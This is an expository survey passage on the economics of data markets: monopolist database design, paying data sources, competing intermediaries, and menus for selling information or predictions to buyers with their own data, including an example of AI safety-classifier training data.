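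| | First-best | Monopolist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.540 | 1.196 |
| Current data | 2.082 | 1.725 |
| Total stored | 2.622 | 2.921 |
| Average benefit to users | 1.976 | 1.798 |
| Storage cost | 0.262 | 0.292 |
| Total surplus | 1.713 | 1.506 |

The monopolist charges forecasters 1.04 and nowcasters 2.55, and keeps the entire surplus of 1.506 as profit. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that whenever the first-best database contains both historical and current data, the monopolist keeps more historical data and less current data than the first-best database would (their Proposition 3).

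The total amount stored is less predictable. Here the monopolist shuts out some users but still stores 11% more data than the first-best amount, because the extra history it keeps for forecasters exceeds the current data it deletes.

Most of the lost surplus, however, comes from denying forecasters current data rather than from what the monopolist stores. If the monopolist kept its own database but let forecasters see the current data in it, the surplus would rise from 1.506 to 1.686. That would recover 0.18 of the 0.21 lost, and the remaining 0.03 comes from storing the wrong data. Switching to the first-best database without giving forecasters access to current data would lower the surplus to 1.453, because they would then have neither current data nor much history. A planner who also had to deny forecasters current data would store exactly what the monopolist stores.

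### How the database changes with the mix of users

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of nowcasters, keeping the variance at 2 and the cost at 0.1.

| Nowcasters | First-best history | First-best current | First-best total | Monopolist's history | Monopolist's current | Monopolist's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.31 | 2.26 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.13 |
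| 30% | 0.74 | 1.73 | 2.47 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 2.08 | 2.62 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 0.66 | 2.36 | 3.02 |

When only 10% of users are nowcasters, the monopolist sells everyone the same plan at the price forecasters will pay. It then chooses the database as if all its users were forecasters, with equal amounts of each kind of data. Nowcasters would gain a lot from more current data, but the monopolist can't charge them for it without losing the forecasters, so the database is too small.

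The monopolist starts to split its users between plans when nowcasters reach about 23% of them. Its stock of history then jumps from 1.06 to 1.54 units, while its current data falls from 1.06 to 1.00. As the share of nowcasters rises further, the monopolist keeps less history and collects more current data. If nearly all users are nowcasters, it keeps no history, and forecasters have nothing to buy. Proposition 2 describes these patterns and also guarantees a single plan, with equal amounts of history and current data, whenever the share of nowcasters is below the threshold's lowest possible value, which is 16% here.

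Eliaz and Spiegler report that the monopolist in this example stores too much data when nowcasters exceed 40% of users. Solving the model for other shares shows that it over-stores across a wider range, when nowcasters make up about 23% to 98% of users. Over-storage is therefore the usual outcome for these parameters once the seller splits its users, but Eliaz and Spiegler establish it only with numerical examples, and it need not occur at other costs.

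With 30% nowcasters, the monopolist even keeps more historical data than current data, which never happens in the first-best. A seller that operates year after year could not do this, because its history consists of current data it stored in earlier years. Eliaz and Spiegler note that the model of such a seller needs an extra constraint that history cannot exceed current data. The constraint is unnecessary if the two samples are general and specialised data. A publisher selling to AI developers could well keep too much general legal writing and too few tax rulings.

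### When the database is always too small

Over-storage disappears in Eliaz and Spiegler's second model, the one with specialised and balanced firms serving young and old customers. If the prior and noise variances are 1 and the database holds N units of data on each group, its value to a firm with a share β of young customers is

[β² + (1 − β)²] × N/(N + 1)

The term in square brackets is 0.82 for a specialised firm with a 90–10 mix and 0.52 for a balanced firm with a 60–40 mix. Equal numbers of firms lean towards the young and towards the old. As before, specialised firms always get the whole database, and balanced firms get either all of it or nothing.

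Suppose half the firms are specialised and a unit again costs 0.1. The first-best database holds 0.83 units on each group. The monopolist keeps only 0.61, because it sells to everyone at the balanced firms' price and so earns from a better database only what balanced firms would pay for the improvement. If 70% of firms are specialised, the monopolist sells only to them. It ignores what balanced firms would have gained and keeps 0.69 units on each group instead of the first-best 0.91. By Proposition 4, the monopolist keeps equal amounts on both groups and always too little.

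The two models differ in whether one kind of data can substitute for another. Forecasters can learn the long-run value from either period, so losing access to one makes them want more of the other. Firms cannot learn about the young from data on the old, so a firm that lost one sample would not pay more for the other. The symmetry between firms also leads the monopolist to exclude balanced firms completely, so it has no reason to enlarge any part of the database for them. A seller is therefore most likely to hold too much data when it restricts some users to a substitute for the data they would have preferred.

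### Data and other excludable public goods

Economists studied goods with this cost structure long before data was widely sold. Eliaz and Spiegler place their model in a line of work that includes Brito and Oakland (1980), who analysed a profit-maximizing seller of a public good from which people can be excluded, and Norman (2004), who looked for efficient ways to provide such goods.

The usual concern in this literature is that too little of the good will be provided. Fraser (1996), in *On the provision of excludable public goods*, found that letting households decide for themselves whether to pay for a television and a broadcasting licence leads to under-provision. The same happens in the young-and-old model, because its two samples grow and shrink together like a single good. In the nowcaster model, the seller also chooses the mix of data, so withholding one dataset may give it more reason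 to enlarge another. A broadcaster that loses some viewers has less reason to make programmes.

*Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion* (Gravel and Poitevin, 2019) distinguishes two cases of what it costs to give people different amounts of a good. If exclusion is free, the provider pays only for the largest quantity that anyone uses. If exclusion is costly, the provider pays for each different quantity separately, as if a town built a small park for some residents and a large one for others. A stored database fits the first case, since the history sold to forecasters is already part of what nowcasters get. Gravel and Poitevin find that even when exclusion is costly, a public authority with imperfect information would often provide different quantities. A well-designed public scheme can therefore offer tiered access, as a monopolist can.

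### Buying data from its sources

Many data sellers have to pay people for their records. Nielsen pays households that report their purchases, and Amazon has run a panel that pays shoppers for data on what they buy elsewhere. In 2020, the start-up Killi paid users $1 a month for their profile and $3 if they added shopping and browsing data.

A seller's spending on storage matches the cost to society, because storage uses up electricity and hardware. But a payment to a data source only partly reflects a real cost, such as the source's time or loss of privacy. Anything above that cost is a transfer from the seller to the source. The seller still counts the whole payment as an expense, and it can often lower the price per record by buying less.

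*A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) models a single buyer of data, or monopsonist. People generate data by using the buyer's app, and they differ in how much they value the time it takes. Those who value it at less than the price offered take part, so the buyer must raise the price to get more data. Suppose it pays three people 30 cents each and a fourth would take part for 40. If everyone gets the same price, the fourth record adds 70 cents to the bill, 40 for the new person and 10 more for each of the other three. The buyer would then turn down a record worth 50 cents, even though the fourth person would supply it for 40.

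In general, let V′(n) be the value of a little more data and P(n) the price needed to attract n records. The efficient amount satisfies V′(n) = P(n), but the monopsonist stops where

V′(n) = P(n) + nP′(n)

The last term is the extra amount the monopsonist must pay for the records it was already buying. If the price were constant, this term would be zero and the monopsonist would buy the efficient amount, provided it captured the full value of the data. A constant storage cost therefore doesn't create this problem.

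Colla Rizzi also lets the monopsonist invest in better prediction technology. When the monopsonist has little data, better technology makes additional records more valuable, but it invests too little because part of the benefit would go to its data sources. When it has a lot of data and good technology, better technology becomes a substitute for additional records. The monopsonist then invests too much, because needing fewer records lets it pay less for them.

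Many data sellers have both kinds of market power. We can see how they interact by taking the example in which half the users are nowcasters and replacing the storage cost with a price paid to sources. This price starts at zero and rises by about 3.8 cents with each unit bought. The slope leaves the first-best database unchanged, because the last source would be paid 10 cents per unit. The combined model gives the following databases.

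| | History | Current data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-best | 0.54 | 2.08 | 2.62 |
| Monopolist that pays for storage | 1.20 | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| Monopolist that buys from sources | 0.88 | 1.26 | 2.14 |

When the monopolist buys data from its sources, it pays them 8 cents per unit and acquires 18% too little data, instead of storing 11% too much. It still holds more historical data than it should, because it still withholds current data from forecasters.

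This argument depends heavily on the company paying every publisher the same price. A company that negotiates separately with each publisher can offer a new one more money without paying the others more, so it has less reason to limit how much data it buys, unless the earlier publishers can reopen their contracts.

### Competition for the same sources

Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* shows why competition among buyers may not raise what sources receive for their data. In the model, intermediaries collect personal data and resell it to a firm. Suppose the firm would pay $50 for a consumer's data and would use it in ways that cost the consumer $20, for example through higher prices. A single intermediary pays the consumer $20, sells the data for $50 and keeps $30.

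Data is nonrival, so a consumer who gets attractive offers from two intermediaries accepts both. The intermediaries then hold identical data, and competition to sell it to the firm drives its price to zero. The second intermediary foresees this and makes no offer, so the first still pays only $20. If the consumer could give the data to only one buyer, the two intermediaries would bid the payment up to $50.

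Competition does help when the firm's use of data benefits the consumer. If that use were worth $20 to the consumer, a lone intermediary could charge the consumer $20 to collect the data. The consumer would gain nothing from paying two intermediaries, so a second would undercut the first, and competition would drive the fee to zero.

How intermediaries divide the data also affects what consumers receive. In Ichihashi's example, a consumer has location data and financial data, and loses $20 from possible leaks only if the firm gets both. An intermediary that collects both pays the consumer $20, which only offsets the loss. If two intermediaries collect one kind each, both have to pay $20, because once the firm has one kind, getting the other causes the full $20 loss. The consumer then receives $40 and comes out $20 ahead.

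Whether competition fails depends on which contracts are possible. If an intermediary could pay a consumer on the condition that they sell to nobody else, bidding would work as it does for ordinary goods and the consumer would receive the full $50. That condition is hard to enforce when intermediaries can't see who else has a person's data. Competition also fails less severely if the intermediaries' services to the firm differ enough that overlapping data keeps some value.

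Ichihashi's intermediaries and Colla Rizzi's monopsonist both pay too little for data, but only the monopsonist collects less data as a result. The intermediaries know exactly what the consumer would lose, so they can pay just that amount and still collect all the data, which moves money from consumers to intermediaries. The monopsonist must offer one price to people with different costs, so when the price is low, some of them don't sell.

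### Sources paid in services or discounts

Most people receive a service in exchange for their data. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a user, several platforms and a firm that buys data from the platforms. Each platform first decides whether to operate and how much noise to add to the data it sells. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the firm decides what to buy. The information in the data is measured by how much it reduces a variance, as with forecasters and nowcasters.

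Suppose the user gains 0.5 from each platform's service. Each unit of information that reaches the firm costs the user 4 and is worth 1 to the firm. A single platform adds enough noise that only 0.125 units reach the firm. The user's loss is then 0.5, which equals the gain from the service, so the user is barely willing to join. The firm pays 0.125, the full value of the information to it. The noise here keeps the user willing to supply data, whereas in a menu it separates customers.

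With two low-cost platforms, there is an equilibrium in which both provide the same amount of information. The firm learns 0.25 units in total but would learn 0.143 from either platform alone, so each platform can charge only for the 0.107 that its data adds. The firm pays 0.214 in total and keeps the rest of the information's value. The user gains 1 from the two services but loses 1 in privacy, so is no better off than with one platform. Fallah and colleagues show that when the user cares enough about privacy, adding more platforms doesn't make the user better off either. If the user had anything to gain, some platform would reduce its noise and sell more informative data.

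The number of data sources depends on the platforms' costs. Each platform earns 0.5 from providing its service, so a platform with costs below 0.5 operates even if it sells no data. A platform with higher costs operates only if the firm pays enough for its data to cover the rest. If the firm values data too little to do that, the platform doesn't operate, and neither its service nor its data is available.

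Shops can also pay customers for data by charging less for their products. Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026), in *Privacy for Sale*, study a monopolist whose sales generate customer records that it can sell to a third party. Because extra sales also bring in data revenue, the seller may lower its price. But the discount only has to satisfy the customer who is barely willing to buy, and other customers may lose more or less than that customer does from the use of their data.

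Suppose one customer values a product at $10 and another at $15. Without data sales, the shop charges both $10, and the second customer gains $5. If the shop sells their records and this costs the first customer $1, it has to cut its price to $9 to keep that customer. The second customer then gains $3 if the sale costs them $3, or $6 if it costs them nothing. Dworczak and colleagues find that this pattern holds in general. As long as the same people keep buying, more intensive data use hurts customers if those who value the product most also mind the use of their data most, and helps them if those customers mind it least.

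## How are prices set when buyers already have data of their own?

The supermarket and the warehouse company wanted to predict different things. Buyers who want to predict the same thing can also differ, because each has its own data that the seller can't see. That data affects both how much a buyer would pay to learn more and which mistakes it still needs help avoiding.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin built the standard model in *The Design and Price of Information* (2018). The buyer faces a single decision and has already learned something from its own data. The buyer's type is the probability it assigns to each state of the world. The seller can produce any experiment at no cost and posts a menu of experiments with prices. The buyer pays before seeing the result, and the price can't depend on the result or on what the buyer then does.

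### One decision, two firms

Take again the firm that earns $10 by launching a product if demand is strong, loses $10 if demand is weak, and earns nothing by staying out. The right decision is always worth $10 more than the wrong one, so data is worth $10 times the increase in the firm's chance of deciding correctly. A firm that gives strong demand a probability θ would otherwise be wrong with probability min(θ, 1 − θ). Therefore

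value of full information = 10 × min(θ, 1 − θ)

The data is worth the most, $5, to a firm that thinks strong demand is 50% likely, and less to firms that are more certain either way. A firm that puts the chance at 20% and one that puts it at 80% would each pay $2, but only good news could change the first firm's mind, and only bad news could change the second's.

*Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) solves the case of two types of buyer. The 2018 model is the special case in which the seller does not compete with the buyer. Suppose uncertain firms think strong demand is 60% likely, so full information is worth $4 to them, while confident firms think it is 80% likely, so full information is worth $2 to them.

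Both kinds of firm would launch without data, so they pay only to find out about weak demand. A partial report that detects a fraction a of weak cases, and never raises a false alarm, is worth $4a to an uncertain firm and $2a to a confident one. If the seller offers it to confident firms for $2a, an uncertain firm could gain $2a by buying it, so the seller has to cut the price of full information by $2a to keep uncertain firms buying that instead. Raising a therefore increases the revenue from each confident firm and reduces the revenue from each uncertain firm by the same amount. If fewer than half the firms are uncertain, the seller earns most by selling full information to everyone for $2. If more than half are, it earns most by charging $4 and selling only to uncertain firms. Offering a partial report never earns more than the better of these two options.

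In another version of the example, sceptical firms that think strong demand is 20% likely replace the confident ones. They would also pay $2 for full information, but without any information they would not launch. The seller can offer them a report that never indicates strong demand when demand is weak, and indicates it with probability a when demand is strong. A sceptical firm launches only after good news, so the report is worth 0.2 × a × 10 = 2a to it. An uncertain firm that followed the report would earn 0.6 × a × 10 = 6a, but it already earns $2 by launching without a report, so the report is worth only 6a − 2 to it, or nothing if that is negative.

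At a price of 2a, uncertain firms have no reason to buy the cheap report as long as 6a − 2 is at most 2a, that is, as long as a is at most one half. The seller can therefore sell sceptical firms a report that detects half of the strong cases for $1 and still charge uncertain firms the full $4. Each further increase of 0.1 in a earns 20 cents more from each sceptical firm but loses 40 cents on each uncertain firm. Raising a above one half is therefore profitable only if fewer than a third of the firms are uncertain, and in that case the seller should raise it all the way to full information, priced at $2.

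| Menu | 25% uncertain | 50% uncertain | 75% uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information for $2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Full information for $4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Full information for $4, half of strong cases for $1 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

When the two kinds of firm are equally common, the two-product menu earns 25% more than any single price.

### Why the cheap report errs in only one direction

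The seller could weaken the report in other ways. Each report in the next table is worth $1 to a sceptical firm, but an uncertain firm would pay very different amounts for them.

| Report | Value to a sceptical firm | Value to an uncertain firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects half of strong cases and all weak ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right 90% of the time in either case | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Detects all strong cases and seven eighths of weak ones | 1.00 | 3.50 |

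If the seller blurred the report evenly and sold it for $1, an uncertain firm could gain $2 by taking it. The best cheap report instead mixes some strong cases in with the weak ones, which withholds the bad news that uncertain firms need. A sceptical firm loses less because it would have stayed out in all those cases anyway. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from credit markets. Very aggressive lenders grant a loan unless they see very negative information, so they only want to buy very negative information.

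Whatever the mix of firms, every report in an optimal menu is completely reliable in at least one of the two states. Suppose a report instead detects 80% of weak cases and 30% of strong ones. The seller can raise both figures by 20 percentage points, to 100% and 50%, and raise the price by $2. Any firm that follows the report is now right 20 percentage points more often, whatever its beliefs, which is worth exactly the extra $2 it pays. The seller collects $2 more from every buyer, and a firm that would not have bought the report before has no new reason to buy it. The same kind of change raises revenue from any report that makes errors in both states.

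A related argument shows why the seller always offers full information as one of its products. If the most expensive product left something out, the seller could add the missing information at no cost and raise the price by the smallest amount that any current buyer gains from the addition. Those buyers would all still buy it, and anyone who switched from a cheaper product would pay more than before.

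### When one price for full information is enough

Riley and Zeckhauser showed in 1983 that a monopolist selling an ordinary indivisible good can never do better than to post one price. Buyers of such a good can be ranked from most to least willing to pay. Bergemann and colleagues explain that information is different because the undecided firm will pay the most for it, and willingness to pay falls as firms lean further toward either choice. The seller can sometimes treat firms that lean one way differently from firms that lean the other.

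Often the seller gains nothing by offering more than one price. A single price is best if firms' beliefs are distributed symmetrically around 50%. For example, if every belief is equally common, the seller charges $2.50, and firms buy if they think strong demand is between 25% and 75% likely. More generally, Falconer and colleagues show that a single price is best if the distribution is regular, which roughly means that beliefs don't bunch too sharply.

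They also compute an irregular case, in which firms cluster around beliefs of about 13% and 63%. The seller charges about $2.54 for full information and $1.72 for a report that detects all weak cases and 78% of strong ones. Firms with beliefs between about 22% and 38% buy the cheaper report. Offering both reports earns the seller about $1.253 per firm, compared with $1.25 from selling only full information at $2.50. The 25% gain in the two-type example depended on having just two sharply different types.

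With two states and two actions, an optimal menu needs at most two products, and selling full information at a single price earns at least half as much as the best menu. One of the two products must bring in at least half the menu's revenue. If the seller instead offers only full information at that product's price, everyone who bought the product will still buy, because full information is worth at least as much to them.

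This guarantee weakens when the buyer has more options, such as several sizes of launch. Bergemann and colleagues construct cases with two states in which the best menu's advantage over a single price grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the number of products in the menu must grow at least as fast. With three states and three actions, the advantage can be arbitrarily large, depending on how buyers' beliefs are distributed, although a single price is again optimal if the distribution is uniform. Because the worst cases were constructed deliberately, they show that a single price can do much worse than a menu, but not that it usually does.

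### Buying data before the cases arrive

A lender that buys a credit report on an applicant already has a view of that applicant. When it licenses past loan records to improve its scoring model, it doesn't yet know who will apply or how the model will score them, only what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, use this comparison to distinguish their model from the 2018 one. In their model, a buyer's type is the quality of its own dataset, and the buyer decides how to combine that dataset with the data it buys. The self-driving company Wayve, for example, trains on data from its own fleet and from partners.

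In their main example, three AI providers want to improve a safety classifier, a program that checks a chatbot's responses and blocks harmful ones. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, and a correct classification is worth $1 more than a wrong one. In every 100 responses, provider A's classifier blocks 10 safe ones and lets 20 harmful ones through. Provider B's blocks 8 safe ones and lets 22 harmful ones through. Both make 30 mistakes, so both would pay $30 per 100 responses for data that removed every mistake. Provider C is less accurate and would pay more. A makes up 2.5% of the market, B 37.5% and C 60%.

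The seller's data is enough to decide some cases, and the buyer uses its own classifier for the rest. If every provider splits cases this way, the seller's best menu has three products.

| Product | False alarms corrected | Missed harmful responses corrected | Price per 100 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For A | 20% | 40% | $10 |
| For B | 55% | 100% | $26 |
| For C | 100% | 100% | $35 |

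This menu earns an average of $31, or 31 cents per response. B's product would correct 5.5 of A's false alarms and all 20 of A's misses. That is worth $25.50 to A, but the product costs $26, so A has no reason to buy it.

### The double deviation

A can do better by buying B's product and also changing how it uses its own classifier. B's product identifies every harmful response, so any response it leaves unsettled must be safe. If A ignores its own classifier and allows all of those, it makes no mistakes. It gains $30 and pays $26. Huang and colleagues call this a double deviation, because A buys a product meant for another type and also doesn't combine the data in the recommended way.

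B would also do better by ignoring its own classifier, and so would C, which could then stop paying $35. The menu that earns $31 works only if buyers don't notice what they can learn from B's product. If buyers can combine data as they like, the seller's best menu is the full dataset for $30, which all three providers buy. This menu earns 30 cents per response instead of 31.

The menu broke a rule called Blackwell monotonicity. A buyer with better data must get at least as high a total payoff as a buyer with a noisier version of the same data, because the better-informed buyer can always add the noise itself. Here the total payoff is $1 for each correct classification, minus the price. A provider that allows everything is right 50 times in 100. With B's product it would be right 100 times and get 100 − 26 = $74. A could get the same $74 by ignoring its own classifier and buying B's product,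 but A's product leaves it with only $70.

This constraint has to rule out every way buyers could make their own data worse, whereas ordinary incentive constraints only compare buyers who keep using their data in the same way. It is especially restrictive for providers whose classifiers are useless. One may block everything, another allow everything, and a third toss a coin. Since each can switch to another's rule, the seller must leave them all equally well off, and so can't charge them different prices based on their mistakes.

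### Why one price can then be optimal

Suppose that under some menu, a provider with a useless classifier ends up with $70 in total. Any other provider could throw its own classifier away and do the same, so it must also end up with at least $70. A provider can also buy nothing, so one that is already right 80 times in 100 must end up with at least $80. Selling only the full dataset, for $30, gives every provider exactly the larger of these two minimums. Providers that make more than 30 mistakes in 100 buy it and end up with $70, and the rest keep what they had.

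No menu could leave buyers with less, but a seller doesn't always earn more by leaving buyers with less, because it may have to sell them less data to do so. Huang and colleagues give a condition under which it does. Let x be the pair of error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses, and let f(x) be the density of buyers with that pair. One price for the full dataset is optimal if

3f(x) + x · ∇f(x) ≥ 0

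at every x. In words, buyers with high error rates must not be too rare. If both error rates double, the density may fall, but not to less than an eighth of what it was. If all possible pairs are equally common, for example, the seller charges $28.87 per 100 responses and two thirds of providers buy.

This result depends on the freedom to recombine. Correcting false alarms and correcting misses are like two separate goods, and the seller is choosing whether to sell them only as a bundle. A seller of two ordinary goods, such as tea and coffee, may earn more from a richer menu even when the same condition holds, because a customer can't turn a taste for one into a taste for the other. A provider, however, can turn false alarms into misses by blocking less.

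Huang and colleagues extend the result to classifiers with more than two categories, as long as buyers' datasets share the same clean labels and differ only in how some of those labels have become wrong or imprecise. For instance, a developer of image software may have labels from annotators who sometimes guessed, or labels such as "dog" that don't name the breed. Without this restriction, their way of ruling out double deviations can fail when there are more than two categories. They also assume that the full dataset removes every mistake, which no real archive does. The theorem therefore gives reason to suspect that targeted versions of a real archive will earn little, because buyers can adapt to them, but it doesn't prove that one price is best.

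### Data designed around what the buyer has

Huang and colleagues assume that the seller's data and the buyer's data are independent once the truth is known, so the seller's data doesn't reveal when the buyer's classifier is likely to be wrong. *Selling supplemental information* drops that assumption, which lets the seller earn far more. The paper illustrates this with concert promoters who price tickets at $50 for students and $100 for professionals.

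The first promoter knows nothing about individual customers and charges everyone $100, so full data is worth $15 per head to it, as before. The second knows whether each customer lives in a house or a flat. 65% live in houses, and 86% of those are professionals, so it charges everyone in a house $100. The other 35% live in flats, and only 40% of those are professionals, so it charges everyone in a flat $50. This earns 0.65 × 0.86 × $100 + 0.35 × $50 = $73.40 per head, which is $11.60 less than it would earn with full data.

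By assumption, only students in houses and professionals in flats are married. The second promoter therefore learns that its usual price is wrong when it finds out that a customer is married, and that the price is right when it finds out that the customer is single. Civil status is useless to the first promoter, which would still charge everyone $100, because most married customers and most single customers are professionals.

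The seller offers full data for $15 and civil status for $11.60. The first promoter buys full data and the second buys civil status. Each learns everything it needs and keeps no surplus. If the two types of promoter are equally common, the seller earns an average of $13.30 per promoter. Its best single price would be $11.60 for full data, which would leave the first promoter with a surplus of $3.40.

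*Selling supplemental information* shows that this works whenever the buyer chooses between two actions, regardless of which datasets buyers have or how common each dataset is. For each possible dataset, the seller creates a product that sends one of two messages, "switch" or "don't switch". The buyer with that dataset gets "switch" exactly when it was about to make a mistake. Another buyer who follows the same messages will sometimes reverse a correct decision, so the product is never worth more to that buyer than to the intended one.

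A safety classifier also chooses between two actions, blocking or allowing a response. A seller that could tell A and B which of their own verdicts to reverse would collect $30 from each and the full value of perfect accuracy from C. The providers' freedom to recombine data would no longer protect C's surplus. C can't replace its own classifier with a list of A's mistakes, because that list doesn't show which responses are harmful.

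With more than two actions, the seller can still capture the data's full value to buyers if only the right action brings a benefit and all wrong ones are equally bad. An example is a doctor choosing among treatments for three diseases, each of which responds to only one treatment. The seller may not be able to capture the full value if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a promoter sells to three equally large groups who would pay $20, $30 and $60. A promoter who can already recognise the $60 group charges everyone else $20. For that promoter, data that separates the $20 group from the $30 group is worth $3.33 per head across the three groups.

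A promoter who can't recognise any group earns $20 per head. Even if the seller mixes the $60 group into the data as confusingly as possible, that promoter can charge $30 to everyone in the batch that contains the $30 group, and earn an average of $25 per head. Some of the $60 customers now pay $30 instead of $20, which is still too low but closer to what they would pay. The data is therefore worth $5 per head to this promoter, who would gain $1.67 if it were priced at $3.33. The seller must either let the promoter keep that gain or give the better-informed promoter a worse product.

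In any case, the demands on the seller are severe. It must know every dataset a buyer might hold and how each one relates to its own, and be able to produce data with just the right relation. Civil status has that relation to housing only because the example was built that way. A credit bureau that adds facts to a customer list can at least see the list, but a publisher selling an archive usually cannot see what a developer has already trained on.

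### Buyers who can gather data themselves

So far, the buyer's own data was fixed before the sale. *Selling Data to an Agent with Endogenous Information* (Li 2021) lets the buyer run its own surveys or experiments after seeing the data it bought. In the cases Li solves in detail, buyers differ in how much they have at stake, not in what they know. If these buyers couldn't gather their own data, the seller would offer full information at a single price.

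Suppose firms want to estimate a number with variance 2, and their loss per unit of squared error is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Full information is then worth up to $200 to a firm. A seller with no rival source charges $100, half the firms buy, and the seller earns an average of $50 per firm, counting those that don't buy.

Suppose each firm can run a survey for $40, which gives it one observation with noise variance 1. As in the earlier table, one observation removes 1.33 of the variance of 2, so a firm with stakes above $30 would run the survey if it bought no data. No firm would run a second survey, because it would remove only another 0.27.

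By Li's theorem, the seller's best menu includes the same observation as the survey. Firms with stakes between $30 and $50 buy it for $40, and firms with higher stakes buy full information for $73.33. Average revenue is $44.67, compared with $42 at the best single price of $60.

No buyer runs a survey under this menu. Li shows that this result holds generally, provided the seller can supply the same information more cheaply than the buyer can. If a buyer were going to gather more data after the purchase, the seller could include that data and add its cost to the price. But the option to run a survey still weakens the seller's position. Firms with high stakes pay $26.67 less for full information than they would if no survey were available, and firms with middling stakes get an observation instead of nothing.

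How much the survey weakens the seller depends on its cost. If it costs more than $66.67, the firm that would be just willing to pay $100 for full information has no reason to run one, so the single price of $100 is optimal again. Under Li's assumptions, a single price for full information always earns at least half of the best possible revenue, and in this example it earns 94%.

### One price, a menu or the whole surplus

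The results differ because of when the buyer pays, whether the seller's data can depend on the buyer's, and whether the buyer can freely combine the two. The table applies to a choice between two actions.

| What the buyer knows when it pays | Seller's data and buyer's data | Combining them | Best offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What its data implies for this decision | Independent given the truth | No scope to change its own signal | One price, or full information plus one product that errs in one direction |
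| Which mistakes its data tends to cause | Independent given the truth | As the seller recommends | Several products can earn more |
| Which mistakes its data tends to cause | Independent given the truth | As the buyer likes | One price, if buyers with high error rates aren't too rare |
| Which mistakes its data tends to cause | Seller can design the relation | As the buyer likes | A product for each type, which takes the whole surplus |

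Buyers who pay in advance may face a single price or lose everything they would have gained, so the timing of payment alone doesn't determine how they fare. Freedom to recombine data protects these buyers only if the seller's data is independent of the buyers' own mistakes. If the seller can target those mistakes, a buyer's best protection is a second source of data, even one it never uses.

AI developers buy training data before they know the cases their models will face, and they combine it with other data as they choose. If the seller doesn't know what other data a developer has, the developer's situation is closest to the third row, where the seller offers all its data at one price. A developer that shows the seller where its model fails, so the seller can supply the missing examples, may get more useful data, but its situation is then closer to the fourth row.

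## When does a seller tailor the data or sell predictions instead?

A data seller can compute a forecast, an index or a recommendation from its data and sell only the result, without handing over any records. This leaves the buyer much less room to avoid a high price by combining the data in its own way, as the buyer of a safety dataset could.

In *Selling Data*, Segura-Rodriguez (2019) studies a monopolist with data on several consumer characteristics. The seller doesn't know which other characteristic a buyer wants to forecast, or how much the buyer cares about accuracy, so it offers a menu of separately priced statistics. In the model, the data and the buyers' targets follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and in which the best forecast of one variable from the others is a weighted sum. Segura-Rodriguez shows that the seller should sell weighted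 sums of its variables. It may need a continuum of them, with the weights changing gradually from one product to the next.

### One number per buyer

*How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (Li, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem with a limited number of buyer types and normally distributed data. Suppose a payments company knows how much grocery and restaurant spending this quarter differed from what everyone expected. These differences, G for groceries and R for restaurants, are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A supermarket wants to estimate G, and a food wholesaler that supplies both shops and restaurants wants to estimate G + R. We can write these targets as lists of weights on G and R, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

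Each buyer again loses one dollar per unit of squared error. The target's variance is 1 for the supermarket and 2 for the wholesaler, so perfect information is worth $1 to the supermarket and $2 to the wholesaler.

Each buyer uses the data to make only one estimate, so the company can make that estimate itself and send only the result instead of both figures. The intended buyer loses nothing, because it would have computed the same number, while any other buyer who takes the product learns less than it would from the data. Li and colleagues prove that any product the seller might have offered, including a noisy or partial sample, can be replaced by a single number, sometimes with noise added. The number is worth exactly as much to the intended buyer as the original product, and no more to anyone else than the original was. The seller can therefore replace each product on its menu this way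 and keep the same prices, even if the dataset has thousands of variables.

A statistic's value depends on how closely it tracks the buyer's target:

value = variance of the target × (correlation between statistic and target)²

For example, G + R has a correlation of 0.71 with G, so it is worth 1 × 0.5 = $0.50 to the supermarket. A statistic with weights v and no added noise is worth (v · θ)² / |v|² to a buyer with target θ, where v · θ is the sum of the products of matching weights and |v|² is the sum of the squares of v's weights.

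### When the seller can take the whole surplus

The company sells G to the supermarket for $1 and G + R to the wholesaler for $2. The wholesaler would gain nothing by buying G instead, since G is worth only $1 to it. The supermarket won't pay $2 for G + R, which is worth $0.50 to it. Each buyer pays the full value of its information, even though the company can't tell them apart.

This fails if the second buyer is a larger supermarket whose sales respond twice as strongly to grocery spending. Its target is 2G, or (2, 0), and perfect information is worth $4 to it. If the company sells G for $1, the larger supermarket buys it, doubles the number and gains $3. Adding noise doesn't help, because it reduces the value to both supermarkets by the same percentage. The company must either charge both $1 or sell to the larger one alone for $4.

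Li and colleagues give the general condition. Let θᵢ and θⱼ be the targets of any two types. The seller can take the whole surplus if and only if, for every such pair in either order,

|θᵢ · θⱼ| ≤ |θᵢ|²

To see why, suppose every buyer pays full value for a perfect estimate of its own target. Buyer i then pays |θᵢ|². The same estimate is worth (θᵢ · θⱼ)² / |θᵢ|² to buyer j, who is tempted to buy it if that value exceeds |θᵢ|². Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

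| Targets | Full values | θᵢ · θⱼ | Can the seller charge both in full? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | $1 and $2 | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | $1 and $4 | 2 | No |
| (1, 1) and (2, −2) | $2 and $8 | 0 | Yes |

The condition limits how similar two targets can be when one buyer has more at stake. If one buyer would pay four times as much as another, the correlation between their targets can be at most 0.5. If it would pay twice as much, the limit is 0.71, which is exactly the correlation between the supermarket's target and the wholesaler's. With slightly higher stakes, the wholesaler would prefer the supermarket's product.

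### Making a statistic worse without adding noise

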